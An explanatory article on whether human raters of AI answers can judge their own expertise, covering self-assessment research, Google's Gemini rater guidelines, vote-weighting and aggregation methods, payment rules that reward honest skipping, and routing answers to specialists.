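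Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, did find the effect when they repeated the newer statistical tests on other data. They measured ability with 18 tests taken at the ages of 5, 10 and 16, so one unlucky score would have had little influence. But the self-ratings were based on what participants thought at 10 and 16 about their schoolwork and how clever they were. Such broad judgements may be a poor guide to how well adults know whether they can check a claim about medicine.

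Both sides accept that weak performers tend to overestimate themselves, and mostly dispute the cause. The reply in *The Psychologist* cites a 2021 study by Lyons and colleagues on telling real news from fake, a task closer to a rater's. The people who were worst at it showed little awareness that they were, and were the most willing to believe false news and pass it on. Regression to the mean could produce some of that lack of awareness, but the false news would still spread.

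By this formula, even someone at the 12th percentile would put themselves at the 54th, and so would tick a box labelled "I know more about this than most people". If the label were "I know more about this than 70% of people", only those above about the 67th percentile would tick it. Real self-estimates scatter around the line, so some weak raters would still tick the box and some strong ones wouldn't, but a demanding statement should separate raters better than an easy one.

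Whether such changes to the question can work depends on why people misjudge their expertise. If everyone's self-estimates are weakly related to their ability, weaker raters still rate themselves lower on average than stronger ones, and a better question could use that difference. If weak raters couldn't recognise their ignorance at all, no wording would help. The evidence for this is disputed, and Gignac's estimate suggests that it would affect very few people.

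### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Overclaiming is saying that you know something you can't know, usually because it doesn't exist. Researchers can measure it by asking people which terms they recognise in a list that includes some invented ones. A list of financial terms might include "compound interest", which is real, and "lateral interest", which is made up for this example. Researchers can tell that a claim to know the second term is false without judging how much the person knows about finance.

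Invented terms also make raters' claims to know real ones easier to interpret. Suppose one rater claims to know nine out of ten real terms and four out of five invented ones, while another claims to know seven of the real terms and none of the invented ones. Without the invented terms, the first rater would look more knowledgeable. But the first rater says "yes" to nearly everything, so a "yes" from the second rater is much better evidence of knowledge.

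A similar mistake could affect ratings of AI answers. When a language model invents a court case or a drug interaction, it usually uses words from the field. Those words may seem familiar to raters who have studied the subject, and raters who feel comfortable with it may see no need to look them up. An "I know law" flag wouldn't show whether a rater recognised the case or only the kind of name it had.

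### "I know medicine" or "I am sure of this answer"?

An expertise flag can cover a whole subject or a single judgement. Zell and Krizan's synthesis supports the narrower flag, because self-ratings correlated more strongly with performance for specific abilities (0.28) than for general ones (0.18). For example, they suggest that people's ratings of how well they shoot free throws should predict their success at it better than ratings of how athletic they are. People can also define a general ability in a way that flatters them. A rater who says "I know medicine" may be thinking of first aid, while the answer being rated is about the side effects of a heart drug.

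In *Effects of objective and subjective competence*, Samimi, Ravana and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge whether web pages were relevant to search requests. Ten workers judged each of 160 pairs of page and request, and the researchers compared their judgements with those of official assessors. After each judgement, workers rated their knowledge of the topic, the difficulty of the judgement and their confidence in it, all on four-point scales.

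The table shows how often workers agreed with the official verdict. It covers the 1,276 judgements left after the researchers removed the work of people who got three or fewer questions right on a ten-question vocabulary test.

| Worker's rating | Knowledge of the topic | Confidence in the judgement | Difficulty of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 67% (138 of 207) | 48% (21 of 44) | 81% (276 of 342) |
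| 2 | 76% (241 of 319) | 61% (103 of 170) | 69% (210 of 303) |
| 3 | 71% (335 of 469) | 69% (368 of 530) | 64% (345 of 541) |
| 4 (highest) | 60% (169 of 281) | 73% (391 of 532) | 58% (52 of 90) |

Workers were right more often when they felt more confident or found the judgement easier. Their accuracy did not rise with how much they said they knew about the topic, and those who claimed the most knowledge were right least often.

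These counts also give a measure of discrimination, which is how well a rating separates right judgements from wrong ones. On this measure, which Steyvers and colleagues also used, guessing scores 0.5 (ties count as half). Confidence scores 0.56, ease (the reverse of difficulty) 0.59 and knowledge of the topic 0.46. Asking about the particular judgement was therefore more informative than asking about the topic, but those ratings still separated right from wrong only slightly. One reason is that workers were reluctant to admit doubt, and rated their confidence 3 or 4 for 83% of judgements.

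The poor result for topic knowledge has more than one possible explanation. Samimi and colleagues suggest that less competent workers may have an inflated view of what they know. But the workers might have known the topic and held stronger opinions about which pages were relevant. Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, and even official assessors agree only 70% to 80% of the time. Earlier studies have had mixed results on whether knowing the topic helps people judge relevance. Factual accuracy is less a matter of opinion, so knowledge might count for more when raters judge it.

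A short vocabulary test identified accurate workers better than asking them how well they knew the topic. Workers who got nine or ten questions right made correct judgements 76% of the time, compared with 62% for those who got between four and eight right. The test measured only how well people understood English and was unrelated to the topics.

### Measuring confidence within one person

Samimi and colleagues' figures combine two possible reasons why confident judgements are better. Confident workers may be better, or each worker may be able to tell their good judgements from their bad ones. A form that asks for confidence on every item depends largely on the second. Nili Ahmadabadi, Haghifam and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Evaluation of Crowdsourcing Platforms Based on Users' Confidence Judgments*, explain how to measure this ability for one person at a time.

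Suppose a rater judges 100 claims, gets 70 right, and marks each verdict "sure" or "not sure":

| Verdict | Sure | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 56 | 14 |
| Wrong | 12 | 18 |

The rater was sure of 80% of the right verdicts and 40% of the wrong ones. The gap between these two rates measures discrimination. A rater who was sure of everything would have 100% for both, and a developer would learn nothing from their confidence. This rater's confidence is quite useful, since 82% of the "sure" verdicts are right, compared with 44% of the others. If the form has more than two levels of confidence, researchers calculate both rates at each possible cut-off, plot them as a curve and measure the area under it. The 0.56 for confidence among Samimi and colleagues' workers is the same measure, but for a group rather than one person.

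This calculation needs many claims whose truth the developer already knows. With ten gold questions, a rater who is right 70% of the time makes about three mistakes, which is too few to show whether the rater tends to be less sure when wrong.

### Choosing workers who know their limits

Before hiring people, a platform can also check how well they judge their own knowledge. Nili Ahmadabadi and colleagues describe an earlier system that gave workers a pre-test and then asked what percentage of the questions they thought they had got right. It recruited those who scored well and whose estimates were reasonably accurate.

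The second condition can catch people who passed by luck. For example, a worker who is normally right 60% of the time has about a one in six chance of getting at least eight out of ten on a test. If this worker knows that several answers were guesses, they will probably estimate a lower score and be screened out. The condition will still miss a lucky worker who is also overconfident, and it may exclude a skilled worker who underestimates their score.

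Researchers found that this kind of selection improved workers' accuracy in sentiment analysis, which involves deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. People can usually judge sentiment from the text alone, but factual accuracy often depends on knowledge that isn't in the text. A pre-test for raters would therefore need to include factual errors from the subjects they will judge.

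Nili Ahmadabadi and colleagues propose choosing workers by how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, and using that confidence when combining the answers. They tested this on a task in which people guessed whether a man or a woman had written a tweet, and report fewer errors than with a conventional system, although the advantage depends on the group of workers. They also argue that a worker's ability to judge their own answers is the same across tasks, so a platform could measure it once, when the worker joins. That would save a lot of testing, but the ability may not carry over between subjects as different as medicine and law. A nurse might know when to doubt a claim about drugs but not when to doubt one about contracts.

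### Applying this to AI answers

No published study seems to have measured how well paid raters' self-rated expertise predicts their accuracy in judging AI answers. The closest evidence is an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people who claimed more knowledge of a topic were not measurably better at judging a model's answers on it. But the participants were members of the public, not trained raters or specialists.

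Item-level confidence may also work less well for AI answers than it did for web pages. A rater who trusts a false answer because it is long or polished may mark it as accurate with high confidence. The style would then have raised both ratings, so the confidence rating would not help identify the error.

If raters answer a question about the subject before seeing the model's answer, good writing can't influence their response. The question can also cover something more specific than "I know medicine". A form could ask "Do you know how long adults should wait between doses of paracetamol?" and have the rater type in the answer. This would check the rater's knowledge directly, though somebody would have to write a suitable question for every prompt.

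Most of the evidence on self-ratings comes from people working without AI assistants, so it doesn't show how an assistant changes people's estimates of their own performance. In Xu and colleagues' study, people became more accurate mainly by adopting the model's correct answers. Someone who has done this for several weeks might remember being right and conclude that they know the subject. Or they might rate their own knowledge accurately but overestimate how well they can check an answer with the assistant's help. If the only question on a form is "Do you know this subject?", raters can't tell whether to report what they know themselves or how well they can check answers with an assistant.

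## What should be done with ratings from people outside their field?

In December 2024, Google stopped letting some of the people who rate answers from its chatbot Gemini skip questions outside their field. These raters worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. The old guidelines told them to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or maths. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* explains that a rater with no scientific background could skip a niche question about cardiology. The new guidelines, which TechCrunch first reported, told raters not to skip prompts that require specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they don't know the subject. They could skip a prompt only if information such as the full prompt or answer was missing,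 or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes a contractor who had thought the point of skipping a task was "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Google replied that raters also give feedback on style, format and other factors. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes the company's statement that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work.

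Google is right that a skip rule, like the one OpenAssistant used, throws away useful judgements of the writing. But Google's new rule makes sense only if the form has separate scales for writing and accuracy. On a form with one overall score, a rater who understood only the layout still has to score the whole answer. The rater's note about lacking expertise also changes nothing unless someone uses it to decide how much the rating should count. The news reports don't say whether Google's form had separate scales or what the company did with the notes.

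Using the ratings only in aggregate doesn't solve this. If Google compares two versions of Gemini by their average ratings, and most raters miss well-written errors, the version that makes more of them could still score higher.

Google doesn't seem to have restored the old rule. In *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, Tangermann summarises a September 2025 Guardian report that raters without special expertise were still checking answers about astrophysics and medicine. One said she was under pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google again said the ratings didn't directly affect its models.

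### Comparing the options

In the two-answer example with an accuracy weight of 0.5, the polished but wrong answer A averages 5 − 2d, where d is the raters' average chance of noticing its error. The plain but correct answer B gets 4, so B wins if d is above 0.5. Suppose that two of ten raters know the subject and have a 90% chance of noticing the error, while the other eight have a 20% chance. Then d is 0.34, and A wins.

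| What happens to the eight non-specialists' ratings | Detection rate | A's score | B's score | Accuracy ratings | Writing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them count fully | 0.34 | 4.32 | 4.00 | 10 | 10 |
| They skip the item | 0.90 | 3.20 | 4.00 | 2 | 2 |
| They rate only the writing | 0.90 | 3.20 | 4.00 | 2 | 10 |
| Their accuracy ratings count a quarter as much | 0.55 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 10 | 10 |
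| They rate the writing, and the developer pays two more specialists to rate accuracy | 0.90 | 3.20 | 4.00 | 4 | 10 |

The average scores here are the same whether raters from outside the field skip an answer or rate only its writing, but skipping loses eight useful judgements of the writing. Both options leave few accuracy ratings. If each answer had five raters instead of ten, and one rater in five knew the subject, about a third of answers (0.8⁵) would get no accuracy rating. The gaps would be largest in obscure subjects, where the reward model would have to rely on what it had learned from other subjects. Filling the gaps by giving unrated answers full marks for accuracy would bring back the original problem.

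Down-weighting keeps every rating, but B wins only if a non-specialist's accuracy rating counts less than a third as much as a specialist's. At a quarter of the weight, B leads by only 0.1 points.

### How often must a flag be right?

The table assumes that the developer knows who the two specialists are. If the developer relies on expertise flags instead, some of the people who claim to know the subject won't. When a share q of the flagged raters really know it, and only flagged raters' accuracy scores count, the average detection rate is

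0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)

This exceeds 0.5 when q is above 0.3 / 0.7, so B wins if more than about 43% of the flags are right.

B can win even if more than half of the flags are wrong. But only 20% of raters in this example know the subject, so if raters ticked the box at random, only 20% of flags would be right. If both specialists tick it, B wins as long as fewer than a third of the non-specialists do too. If only half of the specialists tick it, B wins only if fewer than one in six non-specialists do.

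Flags also become less reliable as specialists become rarer, so they work worst in subjects where most raters need help. Suppose every specialist and a quarter of non-specialists tick the box. If one rater in five is a specialist, half of the flags are right. If one in ten is, only 31% are right and A wins, even though raters are no worse at judging their own knowledge.

Evidence on self-assessment suggests that a general question about expertise may not reach 43%. Self-rated ability correlates with measured ability at 0.29 on average. If both follow a bell curve, and the fifth of raters with the highest self-ratings tick the box, only about 33% of them would belong to the most knowledgeable fifth. That is better than the 20% expected by chance, but it gives a detection rate of 0.43, and A still wins by 4.14 to 4.

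A developer can reduce the share of flags that have to be right by giving accuracy more weight. At an accuracy weight of 0.6, the share is only 19%, which even random flags would just about reach. At 0.4, it is 79%.

### Weighting votes by log-odds

If the form asks whether a claim is true or false, a developer can weight each rater's vote by how often that rater is right. When raters make independent mistakes, and each is right with probability p, the best weight is the log-odds:

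weight = log(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to vote "true" when a claim is true as when it is false. By Bayes' theorem, a "true" vote from that rater multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9. Votes from several independent raters each multiply the odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

| How often the rater is right | Effect of one vote on the odds | Weight |
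|---|---|---|
| 50% | × 1 | 0 |
| 60% | × 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 70% | × 2.3 | 0.85 |
| 90% | × 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | × 19 | 2.94 |
| 99% | × 99 | 4.60 |

One rater at 90% can outvote five at 60%, but not six. Someone who guesses gets no weight at all.

If p is too high, the formula can give a rater far too much weight. A rater who claims to be right 95% of the time, but is really right 60% of the time, gets a weight of 2.94 instead of 0.41 and outvotes a specialist who is right 90% of the time. A rater who claims to be right every time gets an infinite weight and overrides everyone else. The developer should therefore never put a rater's own estimate straight into the formula, and should cap the weight even when p comes from a test.

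Ratings of factual accuracy need a further adjustment, because raters outside their field accept most claims, whether true or false. For example, such a rater might mark an error in 20% of false claims and 5% of true ones, while a specialist might mark an error in 90% of false claims and 5% of true ones.

| Rater | Effect of marking an error on the odds that the claim is false | Effect of marking no error |
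|---|---|---|
| Non-specialist | × 4 | × 0.84 |
| Specialist | × 18 | × 0.11 |

If one of five non-specialists marks an error and the other four don't, the odds that the claim is false roughly double (4 × 0.84⁴ ≈ 2), although a majority vote would call it true. This is a good reason not to delete every accuracy judgement from people outside their field. An error they report is worth following up, while their approval is very weak evidence that a claim is true. This depends on false alarms being rare, because if non-specialists marked true claims as often as false ones, their marks would not help identify errors.

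The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but raters who trust the same smooth sentence don't. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false before anyone votes, and five raters who are each right 60% of the time all accept it. The formula puts the chance that it is true at 88%. If all five reacted to the same confident wording, they provide no more evidence than one rater, and the chance is 60%. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* makes the same point about reviewers in general, that five people with the same misunderstanding will agree and still be wrong.

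### Learning how much each rater's confidence means

Developers can estimate how accurate raters are without knowing the right answers. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as correct. It then counts how often each rater agrees with those verdicts, gives the more accurate raters more weight, and recalculates the verdicts. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing.

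Oyama, Baba and colleagues, in *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-Reported Confidence Scores*, extended this approach in 2013 to include how confident workers said they were. Some workers are overconfident and others underconfident, so the method estimates what each worker's confidence is worth instead of taking it at face value. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers:

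| Rater | Says "sure" when right | Says "sure" when wrong | Effect of "sure" on the odds that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 95% | 90% | × 1.06 |
| Moderate | 80% | 40% | × 2 |
| Cautious | 30% | 5% | × 6 |

The cautious rater rarely feels sure but is usually right when they do. Counting "sure" votes double would suit only the moderate rater.

The companion paper *EM-Based Inference of True Labels Using Confidence Judgments* (2013) reports that including workers' confidence can make the inferred labels more accurate on real crowdsourced data. But the method needs enough judgements from each worker to learn that worker's habits, so it is difficult to use when someone rates three answers about medicine and then leaves.

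Methods that start from the majority also have trouble when most people are wrong. If eight raters in ten miss an error, the two who notice it look unreliable because they disagree with the rest. *Hyper Questions* (Li, Baba and Kashima, 2019) tries to solve this by treating several questions as one. Experts are more likely than non-experts to agree on the whole set of answers, so their set can be the most common one even when they are few.

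For example, suppose that 20% of workers are experts who are right 90% of the time. On each multiple-choice question, 40% of the other workers choose the same tempting wrong answer and 15% choose the right one. The tempting answer then gets 32% of all votes on a single question, and the right answer gets 30%. If three such questions are treated as one, about 15% of workers get all three right and only 5% choose the tempting answer all three times, so the right answers win.

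Li and colleagues found that their method works on artificial and real data when there are few experts. It may do less well with missed errors, because non-specialists who miss them all mark the claims as true instead of giving different wrong answers. With three false claims and a detection rate of 0.2, the largest group would be non-specialists who accept all three, at about 41% of all raters, compared with 15% who reject all three.

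### How sure is the combined verdict?

A developer might also want to know how likely a combined verdict is to be right, for example to accept an answer only if its claims are at least 95% likely to be true. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such probabilities can be trusted, using 39 sets of human judgements on tasks such as labelling images, judging sentiment and detecting toxic language.

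Singer and colleagues found that majority voting is underconfident if the share of votes is treated as the probability. For example, when ten independent raters who are each right 70% of the time split seven to three, the share of votes is 70%, but the majority is right about 97% of the time. Dawid–Skene and similar methods were overconfident. Raters who make the same mistakes could cause this, although Singer and colleagues leave dependence between raters for later work.

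On average, the stated probability differed from the actual accuracy by 12.0 percentage points for majority voting and 13.6 for Dawid–Skene. The researchers then tried temperature scaling, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule. For example, halving the log-odds turns 95% into 81%. Temperature scaling reduced the gap to 5.9 points for Dawid–Skene, but only to 10.6 for majority voting. Averaging several methods before scaling reduced the gap for majority voting to 8.5, but left Dawid–Skene at 7.2, slightly worse than with scaling alone.

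Singer and colleagues also prove that an ideal Bayesian vote is perfectly calibrated, but only if its assumptions about the raters are true. In practice, even with the best statistical method, developers have to estimate how accurate the raters are, and they need some gold questions (items with known answers) to choose the right correction.

### Paying raters to skip honestly

A rater paid per completed item has a reason to guess instead of skipping. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that makes skipping worthwhile when a worker is unsure. The developer bases the payment on gold questions hidden among the others. With three gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, a worker starts with 10 cents. Each correct answer to a gold question doubles the payment, skipping one leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero.

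A worker who is 60% sure of an answer expects to multiply the payment by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so answering is better than skipping. At 40%, the expected multiplier is 0.8, so skipping is better. The break-even point is 50%, which is too low for a true-or-false question because a random guess is right half the time. The developer can raise the break-even point to 75% by multiplying the payment by 1/0.75, or about 1.33, for each correct answer instead of doubling it.

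Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that makes honest skipping the best strategy and also meets their "no free lunch" condition, which pays a worker only the minimum if all their answers to gold questions are wrong.

The rule rewards people for acting on their confidence, but doesn't make that confidence accurate. A rater who believes a false claim because it sounds authoritative will be 90% sure, answer the question, and lose the money. The loss could teach the rater to be more careful, but only if the rater finds out which answer was wrong, and then the developer has to replace that gold question. Cancelling someone's pay over one mistake is also harsh, so the rule would suit a bonus better than a wage.

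In *A Pricing mechanism for task quality-control in crowdsourcing*, Oka, Okimoto and colleagues propose letting workers choose between several reward plans, so that the choice reveals how confident they are. Suppose one plan pays 6 cents for a right answer and 3 for a wrong one, while another pays 7 and nothing. The second plan pays more on average only if the worker is more than 75% sure to be right. Unlike skipping, this method still gives the developer answers from unsure workers, and the developer has a reason to give those answers less weight.

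### What could a model gain from better-matched raters?

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, used simulated raters to test how much expertise matters to a system that learns from feedback. Their version of the Bradley–Terry formula includes a number, β, for the rater's reliability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (r_B − r_A)))

If A is better by one point, a rater with a β of 3 chooses A 95% of the time, one with a β of 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with a β of 0 chooses it half the time. The researchers created four raters, each with a high β for some situations and a low one for others. An AI system used their choices to learn two tasks in a physics simulator, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk.

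| Who judged each comparison | Average score for balancing | Average score for walking |
|---|---|---|
| A rater chosen at random | 396 | 259 |
| The most expert rater for that comparison | 756 | 890 |

Walking improved by a large, consistent amount. The gain in balancing is less certain because scores varied widely between the five runs of each version, with standard deviations above 330.

Some comparisons fell outside every rater's area. Daniels-Koch and Freedman therefore also tried comparing clips of similar behaviour, which were more likely to fall within one area. This raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because the system learned little from similar clips. Questions people ask an AI can also cross fields. If someone asks whether they can sue a hospital over a drug error, rating the answer may take both a pharmacist and a lawyer, because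 neither could judge all of it. Splitting the answer into claims would let each judge the part they know.

These results show how much a system could gain if the developer always knew who the best rater was. The researchers gave their system that information, which they acknowledge nobody has for real people. They also modelled a lack of expertise as random noise, so their unreliable raters still chose the better option more often than not. But real raters outside their field tend to miss the same errors in well-written answers, and collecting more of their choices doesn't cancel those mistakes out. Poor matching of raters could therefore harm a language model more than this experiment suggests.

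### How HelpSteer3 chose its raters

NVIDIA recruited people with suitable backgrounds for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the successor to HelpSteer2. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions compared pairs of answers to over 40,000 prompts.

| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Requirement for raters | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No specialist background | 0.896 |
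| Science, technology, engineering and maths | 4,918 | A degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

Three to five people judged each pair and explained their choice in one or two sentences. The guidelines encouraged them to check claims online but banned them from using language models. The last column gives kappa, weighted so that large disagreements count more than small ones.

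Reward models trained on this data scored up to 82.4% on RM-Bench, the test in which style and accuracy can conflict, compared with 70.1% for the best earlier model. The improvement may not be due to the specialists, because the dataset was also more than four times as large as the previous one and had longer, more varied prompts. To measure the effect of the specialists' credentials, researchers would need to collect ratings of the same answers from people without those credentials and train the same model on each set of ratings.

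The agreement figures don't settle what to do with these ratings either. People with degrees agreed with each other no more than the general raters did, and Wang and colleagues had already removed outlying ratings and the pairs that caused large disagreements. Raters also gave only one overall preference for each pair, so a chemist who noticed a wrong boiling point could still prefer the answer that contained it.

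### Self-report, gold questions or credentials?

Developers have three main ways to find out who knows a subject:

| | Self-report | Gold questions | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few seconds per rating | Writing and checking questions for every subject, plus the raters' time | Higher pay and time to verify documents |
| How raters can cheat | Tick whichever box brings more work or less effort | Recognise the questions, share the answers or ask a language model | Lie about a degree or let someone else use the account |
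| What it covers | Any subject, or a single claim | Subjects that have questions with clear answers | Broad fields, but not every topic within them |

Asking raters whether they know the subject costs the least, but their honesty depends on how the answer affects their pay and workload. Raters paid per item have a reason to overstate their knowledge if admitting ignorance gets them fewer items. Those paid by the hour may claim ignorance to avoid a difficult item. A form that lets everyone rate the writing for the same pay, whether or not they know the subject, gives raters less reason to lie in either direction.

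Gold questions measure accuracy directly, but a fair test needs many of them. As in the earlier pre-test example, about one in six raters who are right 60% of the time would pass a ten-question test with a pass mark of 80%. Twenty questions would cut that share to 5%, while 96% of raters who are right 90% of the time would pass. A developer who covers 50 subjects would need 1,000 questions, and would have to replace them as the answers leaked. The questions also need to include well-written errors, because a rater who accepts everything will score well on a test in which most claims are true.

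Some tasks don't have a single right answer to test against. Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) had people create conversations with an AI system that answers from documents. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, they argue that comparing such work with a gold standard isn't practical. Even a factual answer can be hard to grade. The Hindustan Times article describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the deadline. One reviewer marks the answer correct and another marks it a failure, so somebody has to decide who is right before it can serve as a gold question.

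Rosenthal and colleagues also found that annotators who worked at the same company as the researchers and could talk to them directly produced better conversations than those who communicated through an agency. The groups differed in other ways, including how they were paid, so better communication may not explain the whole difference. The finding is still a reason for developers who use a supplier to check that raters understand what an expertise note is for.

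Raters with credentials may cost less than expected. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that GlobalLogic's generalist raters started at $16 an hour, while its "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. If only one generalist in five knows a subject, each hour of informed judgement from generalists would cost $80. But a doctorate in history doesn't qualify a rater to judge an answer about heart drugs, and a cardiologist is unlikely to work for $20 an hour. Such a workforce can also disappear quickly. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* reports that many of the contractors who lost their jobs in August 2025 were super raters with advanced degrees.

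### Which answers should go to a specialist?

Since specialists are expensive, a developer could have non-specialists rate the writing of every answer and report any error they notice, then send a specialist only the answers with a reported error. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain a factual error. Three non-specialists read each answer, and each reports an error in 20% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. The specialist catches 90% of the errors in the answers they receive.

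| Answers the specialist sees | Number of answers | Errors caught, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 212 | 38 |
| Those in which at least one non-specialist marked an error | 212 | 88 |
| All of them | 1,000 | 180 |

Specialists who follow up errors reported by non-specialists catch more than twice as many wrong answers as they would by spending the same time on random checks. They still miss more than half, because in 102 of the 200 wrong answers none of the three non-specialists noticed anything. That may be acceptable for questions about films or football, but a specialist should check every answer about drug doses, and the developer should leave each of those answers' accuracy scores blank until a specialist has checked it.
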